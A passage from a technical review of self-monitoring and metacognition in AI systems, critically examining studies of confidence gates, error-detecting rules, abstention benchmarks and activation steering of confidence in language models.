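By any of these counts, researchers in neuro-symbolic AI have published little on self-monitoring and shared almost no code for it. The counts can't show that adding self-monitoring would improve systems, because a topic may be rare if people have neglected it, tried it without success, or published the same work under another name. Colelough and Regli write that neglecting metacognition limits reliability, but supporting that claim requires experiments that compare systems with and without metacognition.

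### The case for explicit self-monitoring

In *Metacognitive AI*, Wei, Shakarian and colleagues (2024) propose that metacognitive AI should cover transparency, reasoning, adaptation and perception. They base this on a failure in each area. Their example for transparency is a language model that falsely accused a professor of sexual harassment, and for reasoning, a driverless taxi in San Francisco that dragged a woman 20 feet. For adaptation, they cite game-playing models that needed retraining after slight changes to their environment, and for perception, a robot in South Korea that mistook a man for a box and crushed him to death.

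In Wei and colleagues' notation, f is the ordinary system and g is an added function that assesses it. One arrangement uses f(x) if g accepts x and another function, h(x), if it doesn't. This report calls that arrangement a router, since g takes only the question as input. Wei and colleagues give two reasons for building g from symbolic rules. Rules can contain knowledge that the network did not learn, so they can contradict it, and people can read a rule that describes when a model fails. They exclude methods that only add rules to the training objective, because the logic is then just one more quantity to optimize.

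The four failures show that AI systems make mistakes, but not that a monitor would have caught them. If the robot's vision model was highly confident that the man was a box, a confidence gate would have accepted the label. A rule such as "boxes don't move by themselves" might have caught the error, but someone would have had to write it or collect data for software to learn it from. Wei and colleagues themselves list the lack of benchmarks for self-assessment as an open problem.

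In *Imagining and building wise machines*, Johnson, Karimi and colleagues (2026) argue instead from human wisdom, which they define as a set of strategies for problems that analysis can't solve, for example because values conflict or nobody can assign probabilities to the outcomes. People have many rules of thumb for such problems, which often give conflicting answers. Metacognition helps people gather missing information, choose between the rules and check that the result is plausible. In one example, a leading cardiologist consults a junior colleague who knows the patient's history better.

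Johnson and colleagues grant that language models already have some metacognition. They can sort mathematics problems by the method needed and, on easier problems, judge whether a step went in the right direction. But they still often invent an answer instead of responding "I don't know". Among other remedies, Johnson and colleagues suggest a confidence gate with thresholds learned from validation data. When confidence was low, the system would generate a new answer or look for outside verification.

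This remedy doesn't fit the problems Johnson and colleagues care about most. Learning a threshold requires answers that someone has marked right or wrong, and there is no answer key for another of their examples, a parent advising children who are fighting over money. They acknowledge that existing tests of confidence use well-defined tasks and miss the richness of everyday problems. A gate's success on exam questions is therefore weak evidence that the same design would produce wise advice.

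Chuprov and colleagues make a more practical case. They expect self-monitoring to save computation and also to help systems recognize unusual inputs and resist attacks. They illustrate this with federated learning, in which many computers train a shared model without pooling their data and a server combines their updates. In their experiment, 20 computers trained a classifier of retinal scans, and four of them used data with every label flipped. The researchers compared six ways of combining the updates. Two, Trimmed Mean and Bulyan, failed to exclude all the bad updates in some rounds, and the shared model ended up with a higher loss.

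The experiment shows that some filters work better than others, but it is only loosely an example of self-monitoring because the server judges updates from other computers rather than its own answers. Chuprov and colleagues also acknowledge that most research so far has focused on detecting errors, with less on what a system should do after detecting one. Because a monitor can also be wrong, they call for research on how monitoring errors affect the whole system.

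### Three objections

Chuprov and colleagues answer three objections to their position. One is that computing power will keep getting cheaper, so there will be little point in using it carefully. They reply that reasoning about uncertainty should make systems more robust at any scale, and that saving computation makes AI more affordable and less harmful to the environment.

The claim about robustness is a prediction, with no comparison across model sizes to support it. The claim about savings depends on the price of compute relative to the harm of an error. In the earlier 1,000-question example, an error was as bad as spending 100 units of compute, and the gate stopped being worthwhile when that figure rose above 600. If compute became ten times cheaper and errors stayed as harmful, an error would be as bad as spending 1,000 units, and the slow solver should answer everything. Cheaper compute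 can therefore remove the need for a particular gate, but gates in general would still be needed if developers spent the savings on larger slow solvers.

Another objection is that a system can generate several answers and verify them afterwards, so it doesn't need to predict which questions are hard. Chuprov and colleagues reply that this is less efficient and often too slow for real-time and safety-critical uses. A controller would direct computation in advance to the cases that need it.

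The reply is convincing where verification is weak. The reward model that Cao and colleagues tested, for example, more than quadrupled the cost for little gain in accuracy. But the reply is less convincing where an exact check exists, because a programmer who can run a test suite in a second has little reason to trust a confidence score instead. The two approaches also overlap, since a gate that reads a finished answer acts after the fact too. A system can run the tests first and escalate only the programs that fail.

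The remaining objection is that developers already build such controls under other names. Chuprov and colleagues largely accept this, but reply that the existing methods are separate solutions without a shared theory. Ji, Grossmann and Karimi (2026) take a similar view in *Metacognition Should Be the Scientific Framework for Bounded and Effective Self-Governance*. They describe many existing methods, including comparing several chains of reasoning, searching for missing evidence, calling tools and sending an answer to a verifier, as fragments of one scientific problem. They also observe that researchers often treat monitoring as an endpoint, and that self-correction is fragile and often depends on prompts, verifiers or other outside support.

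If the functions already exist, the question is whether a common framework would improve them. Parts of such a framework are decades old, including Chow's rule for rejecting cases and Russell and Wefald's theory of when to keep computing. A new framework would be useful if engineers could use it to learn something that is hard to see from the separate methods, such as when detecting an error will fail to improve a system's answers. Research on error detecting and correcting rules has produced a result of this kind.

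### Error detecting and correcting rules

*Probabilistic Foundations for Metacognition via Hybrid-AI* (Shakarian, Simari and Bastian, 2025) reviews this method and proves several theorems about it. The method starts with a trained classifier and needs no access to its weights. Engineers then list metacognitive conditions, which are facts about the environment, the sensor, the model or its output that may accompany mistakes. A condition might come from expert knowledge, another label from the same model, or a second model that disagrees.

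Software learns two kinds of rule from labelled examples. A detecting rule has this form, where α is a class:

error in α ← the model predicts α AND (condition 1 OR condition 2 OR …)

If the model predicts α and any of the conditions holds, the system erases the label. A correcting rule assigns a new class, β:

correct class is β ← (condition 1 AND the model predicts α) OR …

In one example, a model labels cars by make (Ford, Toyota or Dodge) and by country (US or Japan). A detecting rule marks "Toyota" as an error if the model has also given the label "US". A correcting rule changes "Toyota" to "Dodge" in the same situation.

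The two labels contradict each other, so at least one is wrong, but we can't tell which from the contradiction alone. If the model labels cars "US" because of their American number plates, "Toyota" may be the correct label, and the rule would erase it. Shakarian and colleagues hope that conditions based on logical inconsistency will keep working when the data change. They call a condition "distribution invariant" if it detects errors in every data source in a given set. They write that inconsistency clearly qualifies, but the number-plate case shows that it may not qualify for each label separately.

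*Rule-Based Error Detection and Correction to Operationalize Movement Trajectory Classification* (Xi, Scaria and colleagues, 2023) gives a procedure for learning the rules that detect errors. For each class, the software starts with no conditions and repeatedly adds the one that catches the most errors, as long as the total loss of recall stays within a limit the engineer sets. Recall is the share of a class's true members that the model finds, and precision is the share of the model's predictions for that class that are right.

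### The effect on precision and recall

Suppose a model labels 1,000 cars "Toyota" and 800 of them are Toyotas, so its precision is 0.80. The data also contains 1,000 Toyotas in total, so its recall is 0.80 too. A condition holds for 100 of the 1,000 predictions, and 60 of those are wrong. Erasing all 100 leaves 900 predictions, of which 760 are right. Precision rises to 760/900, or 0.844. Recall falls to 760/1,000, or 0.76, a relative loss of 5%.

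Shakarian and colleagues prove the general formulas. Let P be the original precision, R the original recall, s the share of the class's predictions for which the condition holds, and e the share of those that are wrong. Then

gain in precision = s/(1 − s) × (e − (1 − P))

loss of recall = (1 − e) × s × R/P

In the example, the gain is 0.1/0.9 × (0.6 − 0.2) = 0.044 and the loss is 0.4 × 0.1 × 1 = 0.04. The formulas hold even when the conditions depend on the errors or on each other.

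Under the precision formula, erasing labels raises precision whenever e is greater than 1 − P, the model's ordinary error rate for that class. This is a low bar. The ordinary rate here is 20%, so a condition under which 25% of the predictions are wrong would pass. If that condition also held for 100 cars, the rule would erase 75 correct labels to remove 25 wrong ones. Precision would rise only to 0.806, and recall would fall to 0.725. Shakarian and colleagues call any condition that doesn't raise precision when it holds "error detecting", so a condition can qualify even if most of the predictions it flags are correct.

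Even the better condition, where 60% of the 100 labels the rule erases are wrong, doesn't clearly improve the classifier. F1, which combines precision and recall, is 0.80 both before and after the erasure. The benefit depends on what happens to those cases next.

An engineer can quickly judge whether a condition is worth pursuing by measuring how often it holds among a class's wrong predictions. Shakarian and colleagues prove that an error-detecting condition is at least as common among those errors as among all the class's predictions. In the example, it holds for 60 of the 200 errors (30%) and for 10% of all predictions. If a condition holds for only 2% of the errors, it can hold for at most 2% of the predictions, so erasing those labels will make little difference to precision or recall.

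### Why detecting an error is easier than correcting it

An error-detecting rule only has to find a group of cases in which the model is often wrong, while a correcting rule also has to pick the right class from the others. Suppose a rule flags 100 cars that the model labelled "Toyota", of which 40 are Toyotas, 35 are Dodges and 25 are Fords. The rule is right to flag 60% of them, but "Toyota" is still the best single guess. Relabelling all 100 as "Dodge" would give 35 right answers instead of 40.

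Relabelling can also lower the precision of the class that receives the new cases. Shakarian and colleagues prove that it can raise the precision of "Dodge" only if the share of real Dodges among the flagged cars is higher than the current precision. If the model had made 500 "Dodge" predictions and 400 were right, adding the 100 flagged cars, of which 35 are Dodges, would lower its precision from 80% to 72.5% (435/600).

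However, precision is a stricter test than accuracy. If 50 of the flagged cars were Dodges and 30 were Toyotas, relabelling would produce 20 more correct answers, even though the precision of "Dodge" would fall to 75%. An engineer who wants the most correct answers should compare how often the new and old labels are correct on the flagged cases, rather than compare the new label's accuracy there with the precision of the new class.

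This difficulty doesn't arise with only two classes, because reversing answers that are wrong 60% of the time makes them right 60% of the time. With more classes, the system needs new information to tell the flagged cases apart, which a slow solver can supply. If the solver got 70 of the 100 flagged cars right, it would add 30 right answers, while the best relabelling in the first version of the example would lose five.

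### Results in three applications

Shakarian and colleagues review applications to GPS trips, images and metal prices. Shakarian co-wrote all three studies and the papers by Wei and colleagues and by Chuprov and colleagues, so none of this evidence comes from an independent group.

Xi and colleagues worked on GPS records of trips made on foot or by bike, bus, car or train. The conditions in their error rules used speed and extra classifiers, one for each class. For example, a trip labelled "walk" becomes suspect if it was faster than any walk in the training data. They applied the rules to three neural networks and scored error detection with F1, where 1 is perfect.

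In *Error Detection and Constraint Recovery in Hierarchical Multi-Label Classification without Prior Knowledge*, Kricheli, Vo and colleagues (2024) gave each image a general label, such as "tank", and a specific one, such as "T-72". Their software learned rules such as "if the model predicts 'tank' but the specific label is not a type of tank, 'tank' is an error". It chose the rules' conditions to maximize the F1 of error detection, whereas Xi and colleagues had maximized the precision of each class. Kricheli and colleagues then used the learned rules to retrain the image models.

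| Task and model | F1 for detecting errors | Use of the rules | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trips, LRCNa | 0.969 | Relabelling | 75.1% | 76.3% |
| Trips, LRCN | 0.875 | Relabelling | 74.7% | 76.0% |
| Trips, CNN | 0.984 | Relabelling | 75.5% | 75.5% |
| Images, military vehicles | 0.832 | Retraining | 54.4% | 62.4% |
| Images, ImageNet50 | 0.778 | Retraining | 85.8% | 86.3% |
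| Images, OpenImage36 | 0.658 | Retraining | 57.7% | 60.1% |

The accuracy figures for images are for the specific labels. The CNN for trips had the best error detection of the networks but gained nothing from correction. It got 245 of every 1,000 test trips wrong. Xi and colleagues do not specify which data they used to score detection, but if the scores hold for the test trips, the rules caught about 241 of those errors, yet correction produced no net improvement. The theorem on relabelling would lead one to expect this result with five classes. A gate could have made much better use of such a signal, but neither study passed the flagged cases to a slower solver.

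The rules for trips helped more when the test data included unfamiliar classes. Xi and colleagues trained the networks without any examples of walking or driving and then tested them on all five classes. Accuracy improved by 6.4% to 8.5%, even though the rules could not assign a class that was missing from the training data. When the software learned rules from 20% of the samples of the missing classes, the improvement reached 17% to 18% without any change to the networks, but accuracy was still only 65%.

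On images, Kricheli and colleagues compared their rules with a neural network they trained to predict the classifier's errors. The rules had a higher F1 on all three image sets, by 3.0 points on military vehicles, 8.8 on ImageNet50 and 2.2 on OpenImage36. An earlier version of the rules, which used the procedure from the study of trips, scored 17 points lower than the neural detector on OpenImage36. The rules' advantage therefore depends on how the software selects their conditions.

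The largest gain in the table, 8 points on military vehicles, came from adding the rules to the training objective. This isn't metacognition by Wei and colleagues' standard, because nothing checks the retrained model's answers as it runs. This result shows that learned rules can be a useful source of training data about a model's mistakes, but it doesn't show how well they would work in a gate.

Contradictions between labels also exposed only a small share of the mistakes. Before retraining, the military-vehicle model gave inconsistent labels to 126 of 1,621 test images, but it got the specific label wrong on about 740. Checking only for consistency could have caught at most 17% of those errors. To find more, Kricheli and colleagues added conditions from a second image model and from classifiers for individual classes. Each of these models has to run on every image, which adds to the controller's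 overhead.

For metal prices, the conditions came entirely from other models. Lee, Ngu and colleagues (2024), in *Metal Price Spike Prediction via a Neurosymbolic Ensemble Approach*, predicted sudden rises in the prices of cobalt, copper, magnesium and nickel. Compared with the best neural models, their method improved precision by up to 6.4%, recall by up to 29.4% and F1 by up to 13.2%. Recall can rise because the correcting rules can add a spike that one model missed but another detected. Because the baselines were single models, some of the benefit may come from combining several models and not from the rules that combine them.

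## Behavioural tests: do models know when they are wrong, and do they act on it?

Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, found that language models with up to 52 billion parameters could judge their own answers and predict which questions they would get right. Larger models were generally better at judging their answers. Kadavath and colleagues also noted that a model trained to predict its own success might only be learning how hard a question is in general.

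Researchers have since tested whether models act on such judgements. In a behavioural test, a model can decline, bet or ask for help, and researchers compare its choices with its mistakes. The test needs no access to the model's internals, so it also works on commercial models. *Agentic Large Language Models* calls the failure to act on available information the "knowing–doing gap".

### MIRROR

*MIRROR* (Wang, 2026) tested 16 models from eight labs on 5,000 questions in eight domains, such as arithmetic, spatial reasoning and social understanding. It measured confidence in five ways: how many points, from 1 to 10, a model bet on its answer; whether it skipped a question for a guaranteed point; whether it chose an easy question or a hard one; whether it called on a tool or an expert; and how much it hedged in an ordinary answer.

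The bets and skips show little more than whether a model estimates its chance of being right as above or below 50%. Skipping earns 1 point, a right answer earns 3 and a wrong one loses 1, so a model maximizing its expected score should skip whenever its chance is below 50%. In the betting test, the model gains or loses the number of points it stakes, so the best bet is 10 if its chance is above 50% and 1 if it is below. The five measures also barely agreed on which questions were hard. Wang averaged the rank correlations between them for each of eight models, and the averages ran from 0.36 for DeepSeek R1 to −0.06 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, with five of the eight below 0.1.

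The main experiment used 597 tasks, each with two parts from different domains. A model could answer a part itself, use a tool or defer. Wang called a domain weak for a model if its accuracy there, in ordinary answers, was below its own median. The confident failure rate is the share of weak-domain parts that the model answered itself and got wrong. Wang measured it under four conditions:

| Condition | Confident failure rate |
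|---|---|
| The model gets no information about its accuracy | 0.600 |
| The model sees its own scores in each domain | 0.605 |
| The model sees its scores and an instruction to act on them | 0.514 |
| An external router uses the scores to decide | 0.143 |

Wang concludes that models have useful knowledge of their weaknesses but don't act on it, and that only an external constraint helps. *Agentic Cognitive Depth* (Upreti, Sypherd and Belle, 2026) cites the result as a case of monitoring without control.

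The word "only" is too strong, because the instruction lowered the rate by a statistically significant 9 points. In data from 11 of the models, it also reduced the share of parts they answered themselves by 8.2 percentage points, and the share they answered correctly themselves by 2.2 points. About 73% of the extra deferrals therefore replaced errors, compared with an error rate of 63% among all the parts they had been answering, so the models were slightly more likely to defer where they were wrong.

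### Why the router's rate had to fall

An error counts as a confident failure only if the model answers a weak-domain question itself. A deferral never counts, even if the person or tool that receives the question gets it wrong. The router sends weak-domain questions away, so it removes the cases that the measure counts. In a separate comparison, routing by domain brought the confident-failure rate to exactly zero, and would have done so even if the slow solver had got every question wrong.

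The same comparison included confidence gates that escalated 48.4% of questions, the same share as the router. One gate, a simple confidence threshold, left a confident failure rate of 31.7%. This doesn't make it worse than the router, because the rate counts only errors in weak domains. Suppose a model answers 100 questions, half of them in weak domains, and gets 30 of the weak-domain questions and 20 of the others wrong. The router escalates all 50 weak-domain questions, so its confident failure rate is zero, but it misses the 20 other errors. A confidence gate that also escalates 50 questions might catch 25 of the weak-domain errors and 18 of the others. Its confident failure rate is 10% (5 of the 50 weak-domain questions), but it misses only 7 errors in total.

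In the main experiment, the models would have failed on 61.3% of the cases that the router escalated, so the other 38.7% of escalations were unnecessary. Without the router, the models failed on 60.0% of weak-domain parts. Escalating weak-domain parts at random would therefore have been almost as accurate, as one would expect when the router's rule ignores the individual question.

Overall success is a fairer test. When Wang checked 540 escalated cases, the people and tools that received them were right 50.2% of the time. At that accuracy, the router raises the whole system's success rate from 37.3% to 47.5%. The models were right on about 45% of the cases they kept, so sending every case to the same people and tools would have raised the rate further, to 50.2%, if they did equally well on the kept cases. With recipients that were right 80% of the time, the router would reach 62.3%, so most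 of the benefit depends on who receives the question.

The conclusion also overstates the evidence that models know their weaknesses. The "MIRROR gap", which averages 0.170, is the absolute difference between a model's accuracy when it bets and its accuracy when it answers normally. Wang treats it as a measure of overconfidence, but it can't be negative and doesn't involve the size of the bets. An index built from the gap is lower for models that fail less, yet Wang interprets negative values to mean that a model "knows better than it acts". DeepSeek V3, with a confident failure rate of 1.000, has the highest index of all 16 models.

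Several of the paper's figures are inconsistent. The headline reduction in confident failures is 76%, but a table comparing MIRROR with other benchmarks gives 62%, and a check using the main definition of a weak domain gives 53%. The router ran in only two of the three versions of the experiment, and the reduction was about 60% in each, which is hard to reconcile with 76% overall. The text gives 0.937 as the highest confident failure rate without the router, while the results table lists 1.000. One appendix reports that 28% of the main experiment's data is missing, and another reports 3–4%. Counting missing results as errors reduces the headline figure to about 56%.

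Only one of the 16 models, Gemini 2.5 Pro, was a proprietary frontier model, and Google has released newer ones since. The 20 people in a pilot had a confident failure rate of zero, but they also got nearly all the questions in the confidence test right. The rate depends on ability as well as judgement, since a model can't fail confidently on a question it gets right.

### Keeping or withdrawing an answer

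*The Metacognitive Monitoring Battery*, also by Cacioli, uses a simpler test. It has 524 items in six areas, including learning, attention and social reasoning. One item asks which is larger, 0.000999 or 0.00100. After each answer, the model chooses whether to keep or withdraw it, and whether to bet that it is right. The main score is the percentage of wrong answers the model withdraws minus the percentage of right answers it withdraws. A model that withdraws 50% of its wrong answers and 10% of its right ones scores 40 points.

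Cacioli tested 20 models and described three profiles. Five models, including four from Google's Gemini family, kept at least 95% of their answers whether they were right or wrong. DeepSeek R1 withdrew 91–99% of its answers even though nearly all of them were right. Eight models were selective, with an average score of at least 15 points. The other six didn't fit a single profile on average, and many models behaved differently across areas.

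Cacioli interprets blanket confidence as consistent with monitoring without control. However, a model with no information about its accuracy would also keep every answer. Keeping every answer is also nearly the best policy for a model that is almost always right, such as Gemini 3 Flash, which made only 14 errors on the 362 items in four of the areas. Six deliberately misleading items give clearer evidence of a problem, because 17 of the 20 models got all six wrong but kept and bet on every answer.

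The ranking by accuracy looks almost like the reverse of the ranking by monitoring:

| Model | Accuracy rank | Monitoring rank |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5 | 1 | 9 |
| Qwen 80B Think | 4 | 18 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6 | 19 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 9 | 1 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 13 | 2 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 18 | 17 |

But across all the models, the correlation between accuracy and the monitoring score is 0.16, whereas a true inversion would make it strongly negative. Accuracy is therefore a weak predictor of monitoring in this test. Cacioli also cites his study of token probabilities as support, but that result no longer held after he corrected the marking.

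Some individual scores depend on very few errors. Claude Sonnet 4.6 got its highest score, 93 points, in the area that includes comparing numbers. It answered 86 of the 88 items correctly, so the score depends on its withdrawing two wrong answers. Without this area, its average would fall from 39 points to 26. Moving the profiles' cut-offs by 5 points reclassifies 9 or 10 of the 20 models. Each model saw each item only once. *The Metacognitive Probe* (2026), a similar test of eight models, missed its own reliability standard on four of its five tasks.

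Training a model to reason at length may make it less likely to withdraw. In the battery, the ordinary version of Qwen 80B scored 29.5 points and the reasoning version scored 1.5. *TRIAGE* (2026) cites an earlier benchmark in which training for reasoning reduced abstention by about 24% on average. However, DeepSeek R1, also a reasoning model, withdrew nearly everything. The review *Metacognition in LLMs* (2026) concludes that better reasoning doesn't automatically improve self-monitoring and can impair it.

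### Overconfidence or failure to act

A model may answer when it should abstain because it reports low confidence but answers anyway, or because its confidence is too high. In the first case, a controller can apply a threshold to the stated confidence. In the second, the controller needs a better signal, or at least recalibrated confidence scores.

*Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) found that models answer questions even when their stated confidence is too low to justify the risk. In its test, RiskEval, a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses λ points and abstaining scores 0. The best policy is to answer only when confidence is at least λ/(1 + λ), which is 91% for a penalty of 10 and 99% for a penalty of 100. Models answered almost everything even at the highest penalty. Telling them to use their confidence when deciding whether to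 answer changed very little.

The researchers then applied the threshold themselves, using each model's stated confidence. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions, this improved the scores of all ten models at high penalties. With scores scaled by the size of the penalty, GPT-5-nano rose from −0.688 to −0.004 and Gemini 3 Flash from −0.517 to −0.169. But every score was below zero, so each model would have done better by abstaining on every question. The threshold could not fully compensate for inflated confidence, such as that of GPT-4.1-mini, which stated an average confidence of 91% and had an ECE of 0.84.

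Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, attributed more of the problem to overconfidence. They offered models a series of nine coding contracts, with tasks chosen so that each model could do half of them. Each contract paid $1 for success and charged $1 for failure, so a model should accept one if its chance of success is above 50%. The models' decisions were roughly rational given their own estimates of success, but those estimates were too high. After seeing its own failures, Claude Sonnet 3.5 cut its acceptance rate to about 50% and made more money. GPT-4.1 barely changed its behaviour, and its profit stayed near zero.

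Both results would make sense if models respond to their own confidence but hardly at all to the size of the penalty. A model that states an 80% chance of success should accept when success and failure have equal stakes. At the same confidence, it should abstain if a mistake loses 100 points, but models mostly don't.

Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, had models answer a question and rate their confidence, without knowing that they would later choose between showing the answer to a user and responding "I don't know". In four models without extended reasoning, the ratings predicted this choice better than they predicted whether the answer was right. The median difference in AUROC was 0.13 when models rated themselves on a scale with verbal labels. Token probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones better than the labelled ratings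 did, with an AUROC of 0.62 to 0.80 compared with 0.53 to 0.65. Kumaran also altered one model's internal activations to test whether the link between stated confidence and action was causal.

This evidence suggests that models act on their stated confidence to some extent, but that stated confidence omits much of the information in their token probabilities. *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs* (2025) also found that models make some use of an internal signal. When models in a game could delegate questions, their choices partly followed their earlier token probabilities, even after controls for surface features of the questions. The effect was limited and depended on the context.

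### Ratings other than confidence

Asking a model how confident it is may not be the best way to have it assess its answer. In *Beyond Confidence*, Bhattacharyya, Khanna and colleagues (2026) had 12 models complete 38 kinds of task and then rate seven qualities from 1 to 10, including their confidence, their ability, the effort the task required, and how pleasant it was.

Ratings of effort and ability generally predicted failure at least as well as confidence did. Replacing confidence with each model's best rating raised AUROC by 7 to 10 points on average. This somewhat overstates the gain, because the researchers chose the best rating after seeing the results, and confidence was one of the options. In a separate analysis, though, effort added information that confidence lacked, especially for open models. Effort was usually the best predictor on reasoning tasks, while confidence and ability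 were more often best when a model only had to recall a fact. Ratings of pleasantness and other feelings added little.

The researchers also tested whether such ratings help models abstain. On hard tasks, a model had to answer, could abstain freely, or had to consider its confidence or expected effort before deciding whether to answer. The table shows accuracy on the questions each model answered.

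| Model | Must answer | May abstain | Considers confidence first | Considers effort first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 28.2% | 32.2% | 35.2% | 39.4% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 38.2% | 44.4% | 45.7% | 46.9% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 52.4% | 52.5% | 52.8% | 53.0% |

Gemini 3 Flash gained almost nothing because it rarely abstained on questions it would get wrong, even though its ratings before each task were informative. It also kept nearly all its answers in Cacioli's battery, and its RiskEval score improved when the researchers applied an external threshold. Yet Cao and colleagues found that its confidence ranks problems well. These results make Gemini 3 Flash the clearest behavioural example of monitoring without control. A confidence gate suits such a model because the controller reads the score and the model doesn't have to decide when to stop.

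### Self-knowledge or question difficulty

A model's ratings could predict its errors in all these tests without the model having any access to its own state. It might have learned that models usually fail on long calculations or obscure dates, and base its ratings on that.

Comparing models helps separate the two explanations. If a model has special knowledge of itself, it should predict its own success better than another model can. *Generalized Correctness Models* (Xiao, Patil and colleagues, 2025) trained Llama3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B to predict whether Llama would get questions right. Llama's predictions were 77.6% accurate, and Qwen's were 78.2% accurate.

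Moran and Whiting (2026), in *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition*, asked 20 models whether they could answer questions from six benchmarks. On factual questions, the models largely agreed on which were hard and differed mainly in how readily they said yes. After adjusting for overall accuracy, the researchers found that when one model said yes and another said no, their answers barely helped predict which would do better. The apparent exception was mathematics, where the reasoning models were trying to solve the problems before saying whether they could.

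Some evidence points the other way. Bhattacharyya and colleagues found that larger models reported less effort on the same tasks, and that these ratings still predicted failure after controlling for task difficulty. However, a model could report less effort because it has learned that it is generally capable, without being able to estimate its chances on a particular question.

In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict whether a model would answer correctly, using either its own internal activations or those of another model. They tested three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. On full sets of questions, a model's own activations gave little or no advantage. But the models were right or wrong together on about 80% of factual questions, which could hide any information found only in a model's own activations. On the questions where the models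 differed, their own activations gave an advantage of about 5% for facts and none for mathematics. Small models' activations therefore seem to contain a little private information about what the models can recall, but behavioural tests alone can't show whether it affects their stated confidence.

The distinction matters more for escalating than for abstaining. A measure of general difficulty is enough for a model to decline hard questions, but it is a poor guide to escalation because it picks out many questions that the slow solver also gets wrong. In the tests by Ashuach and colleagues, the probes were much less accurate on questions where the models differed, which include every question that escalation can fix.

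## Experiments that alter or train a model's confidence

A model's confidence can predict whether it will abstain without influencing that decision. For example, a question about a famous person might raise the model's confidence and separately make it more willing to answer. To show that confidence itself affects abstention, researchers have to change the confidence while keeping the question the same.

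### Steering confidence

Activation steering changes a language model's activations, the long lists of numbers that its layers produce as it processes text. Researchers average the activations for a group of questions on which the model is confident, do the same for a group on which it isn't, and subtract one average from the other. The difference is a direction in the space of activations. They then add a multiple of that direction to the activations while the model works on a new question. The wording of the question stays the same, so any change in behaviour must come from the added direction.

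Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, applied this method to abstention. They turned SimpleQA, a set of hard factual questions, into a four-option multiple-choice test and gave 1,000 questions to GPT-4o, Gemma 3 27B, DeepSeek 671B and Qwen 80B. In the first round the models had to answer, and the researchers measured confidence as the probability of the chosen option, rescaled to match accuracy. In the second round the models could also abstain. The prompt warned that some questions might have no correct answer, although every question had one.

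GPT-4o abstained on 56.6% of the questions. Its confidence in the first round had about ten times as large an effect on abstention as the question's difficulty, the availability of relevant text on Wikipedia, or any measure of the question's topic and wording. When its confidence was about 77%, it was equally likely to answer or abstain.

But GPT-4o relied only loosely on its confidence when choosing which questions to answer. Its accuracy was 63.7% when it had to answer every question and 69.1% on the questions it chose to answer, a small gain given that it declined more than half. The AUROC of its confidence was 0.746. If confidence follows two bell curves of equal width, one for right answers and one for wrong, an external gate that selected the same number of questions by confidence would raise accuracy on them to about 82%.

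The steering experiment used only Gemma because steering requires access to the model's activations. Kumaran and colleagues built the steering direction from 50 questions that Gemma had answered correctly, 25 with high confidence and 25 with low confidence. They then steered Gemma on 500 other questions. Without steering, Gemma abstained on about 28% of them. The strongest push towards low confidence raised the abstention rate to 66.5%, and the strongest push towards high confidence lowered it to 7.0%.

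This is good evidence that a signal inside the model linked to confidence drives abstention, but the signal may not be the model's belief that it is right. The researchers defined high confidence as a large gap between the probability of the best answer and the probability of abstaining, so the direction may partly represent willingness to answer. They attribute 67% of the effect to a shift of probability from abstaining to answering, and 26% to a change in the rule that links confidence to abstention. The 67% figure is less informative than it looks because Gemma always chose the most probable option, so moving probability away from "abstain" is almost the same as abstaining less.

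Steering didn't make Gemma much better at choosing which questions to answer. Adding the same direction on every question works much like moving the threshold for answering. At the most cautious setting, Gemma answered 33.5% of the questions and got 59.2% of those right. At the least cautious setting, it answered 93% and got 53.7% of those right.

In a further round, the prompt told the models to abstain if their confidence was below a given percentage. All four abstained more as the percentage rose, whereas the models in RiskEval, which had to work out the threshold from a penalty, barely reacted. The four models still didn't follow the instruction exactly. When GPT-4o was 80% confident, it was already as likely to abstain as to answer at a threshold of only 46%. Gemma hardly abstained at thresholds below 80% until the researchers reworded the prompt.

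The models' stated confidence also predicted abstention, even after the researchers accounted for token probabilities. But stated confidence was the worse signal, with an AUROC between 0.53 and 0.60, compared with 0.63 to 0.75 for token probabilities. Better calibration wouldn't fix this, since rescaling GPT-4o's stated confidence cut its ECE from 0.266 to 0.001 but left its AUROC at 0.546.

All these results come from factual multiple-choice questions, which the models answered with a single token and no written reasoning. A model's confidence may rise or fall as it reasons over several pages, and Kumaran and colleagues leave open whether the same mechanism controls when a model checks a step or abandons an approach.

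### Predicting hidden states

A model may be unable to report an internal state that affects its decisions. Steinmetz Yalon, Goldstein and colleagues (2026), in *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models*, tested this with questions accompanied by a false claim, such as a Reddit post with the claim that New York is the capital of France. To measure how strongly each answer, Paris or New York, was present inside the model as it reasoned, they copied its activations into a second run with a neutral prompt and checked whether the resulting text mentioned that answer.

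Each model then saw 30 examples labeled 1, 2 or 3 for how strongly an answer had been present, and had to label new questions. The prompt described the labels only as a score for the activation of the model's "brain". Gemma 3 27B was right 42% of the time for the false answer and 48% for the true one. Llama 3.3 70B was right 54% of the time for the false answer and 46% for the true one. Guessing would be right 33% of the time.

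The models might have based these labels on the text alone, so the researchers also had each model predict the other's labels. In the 356 of 1,000 cases where the two models' internal states clearly differed, each model predicted its own state better than the other's. In another test, the researchers inserted activations for the false answer into Gemma without changing the text. Gemma then gave that answer the highest label in 47% of cases, up from 17%, while inserting activations for an unrelated answer changed little.

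This is stronger evidence of self-knowledge than most of the behavioural tests, which found that a model predicts its own success hardly better than other models can. But the models were predicting how strongly an answer was present, not whether it was right, and a false answer can be very strongly present. The ability was also weak and uneven. Llama did barely better than chance on a second task, working out what a pronoun refers to. Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues add that only a study of the mechanism could confirm that the models have a separate process for monitoring themselves.

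### Correcting the decision to escalate

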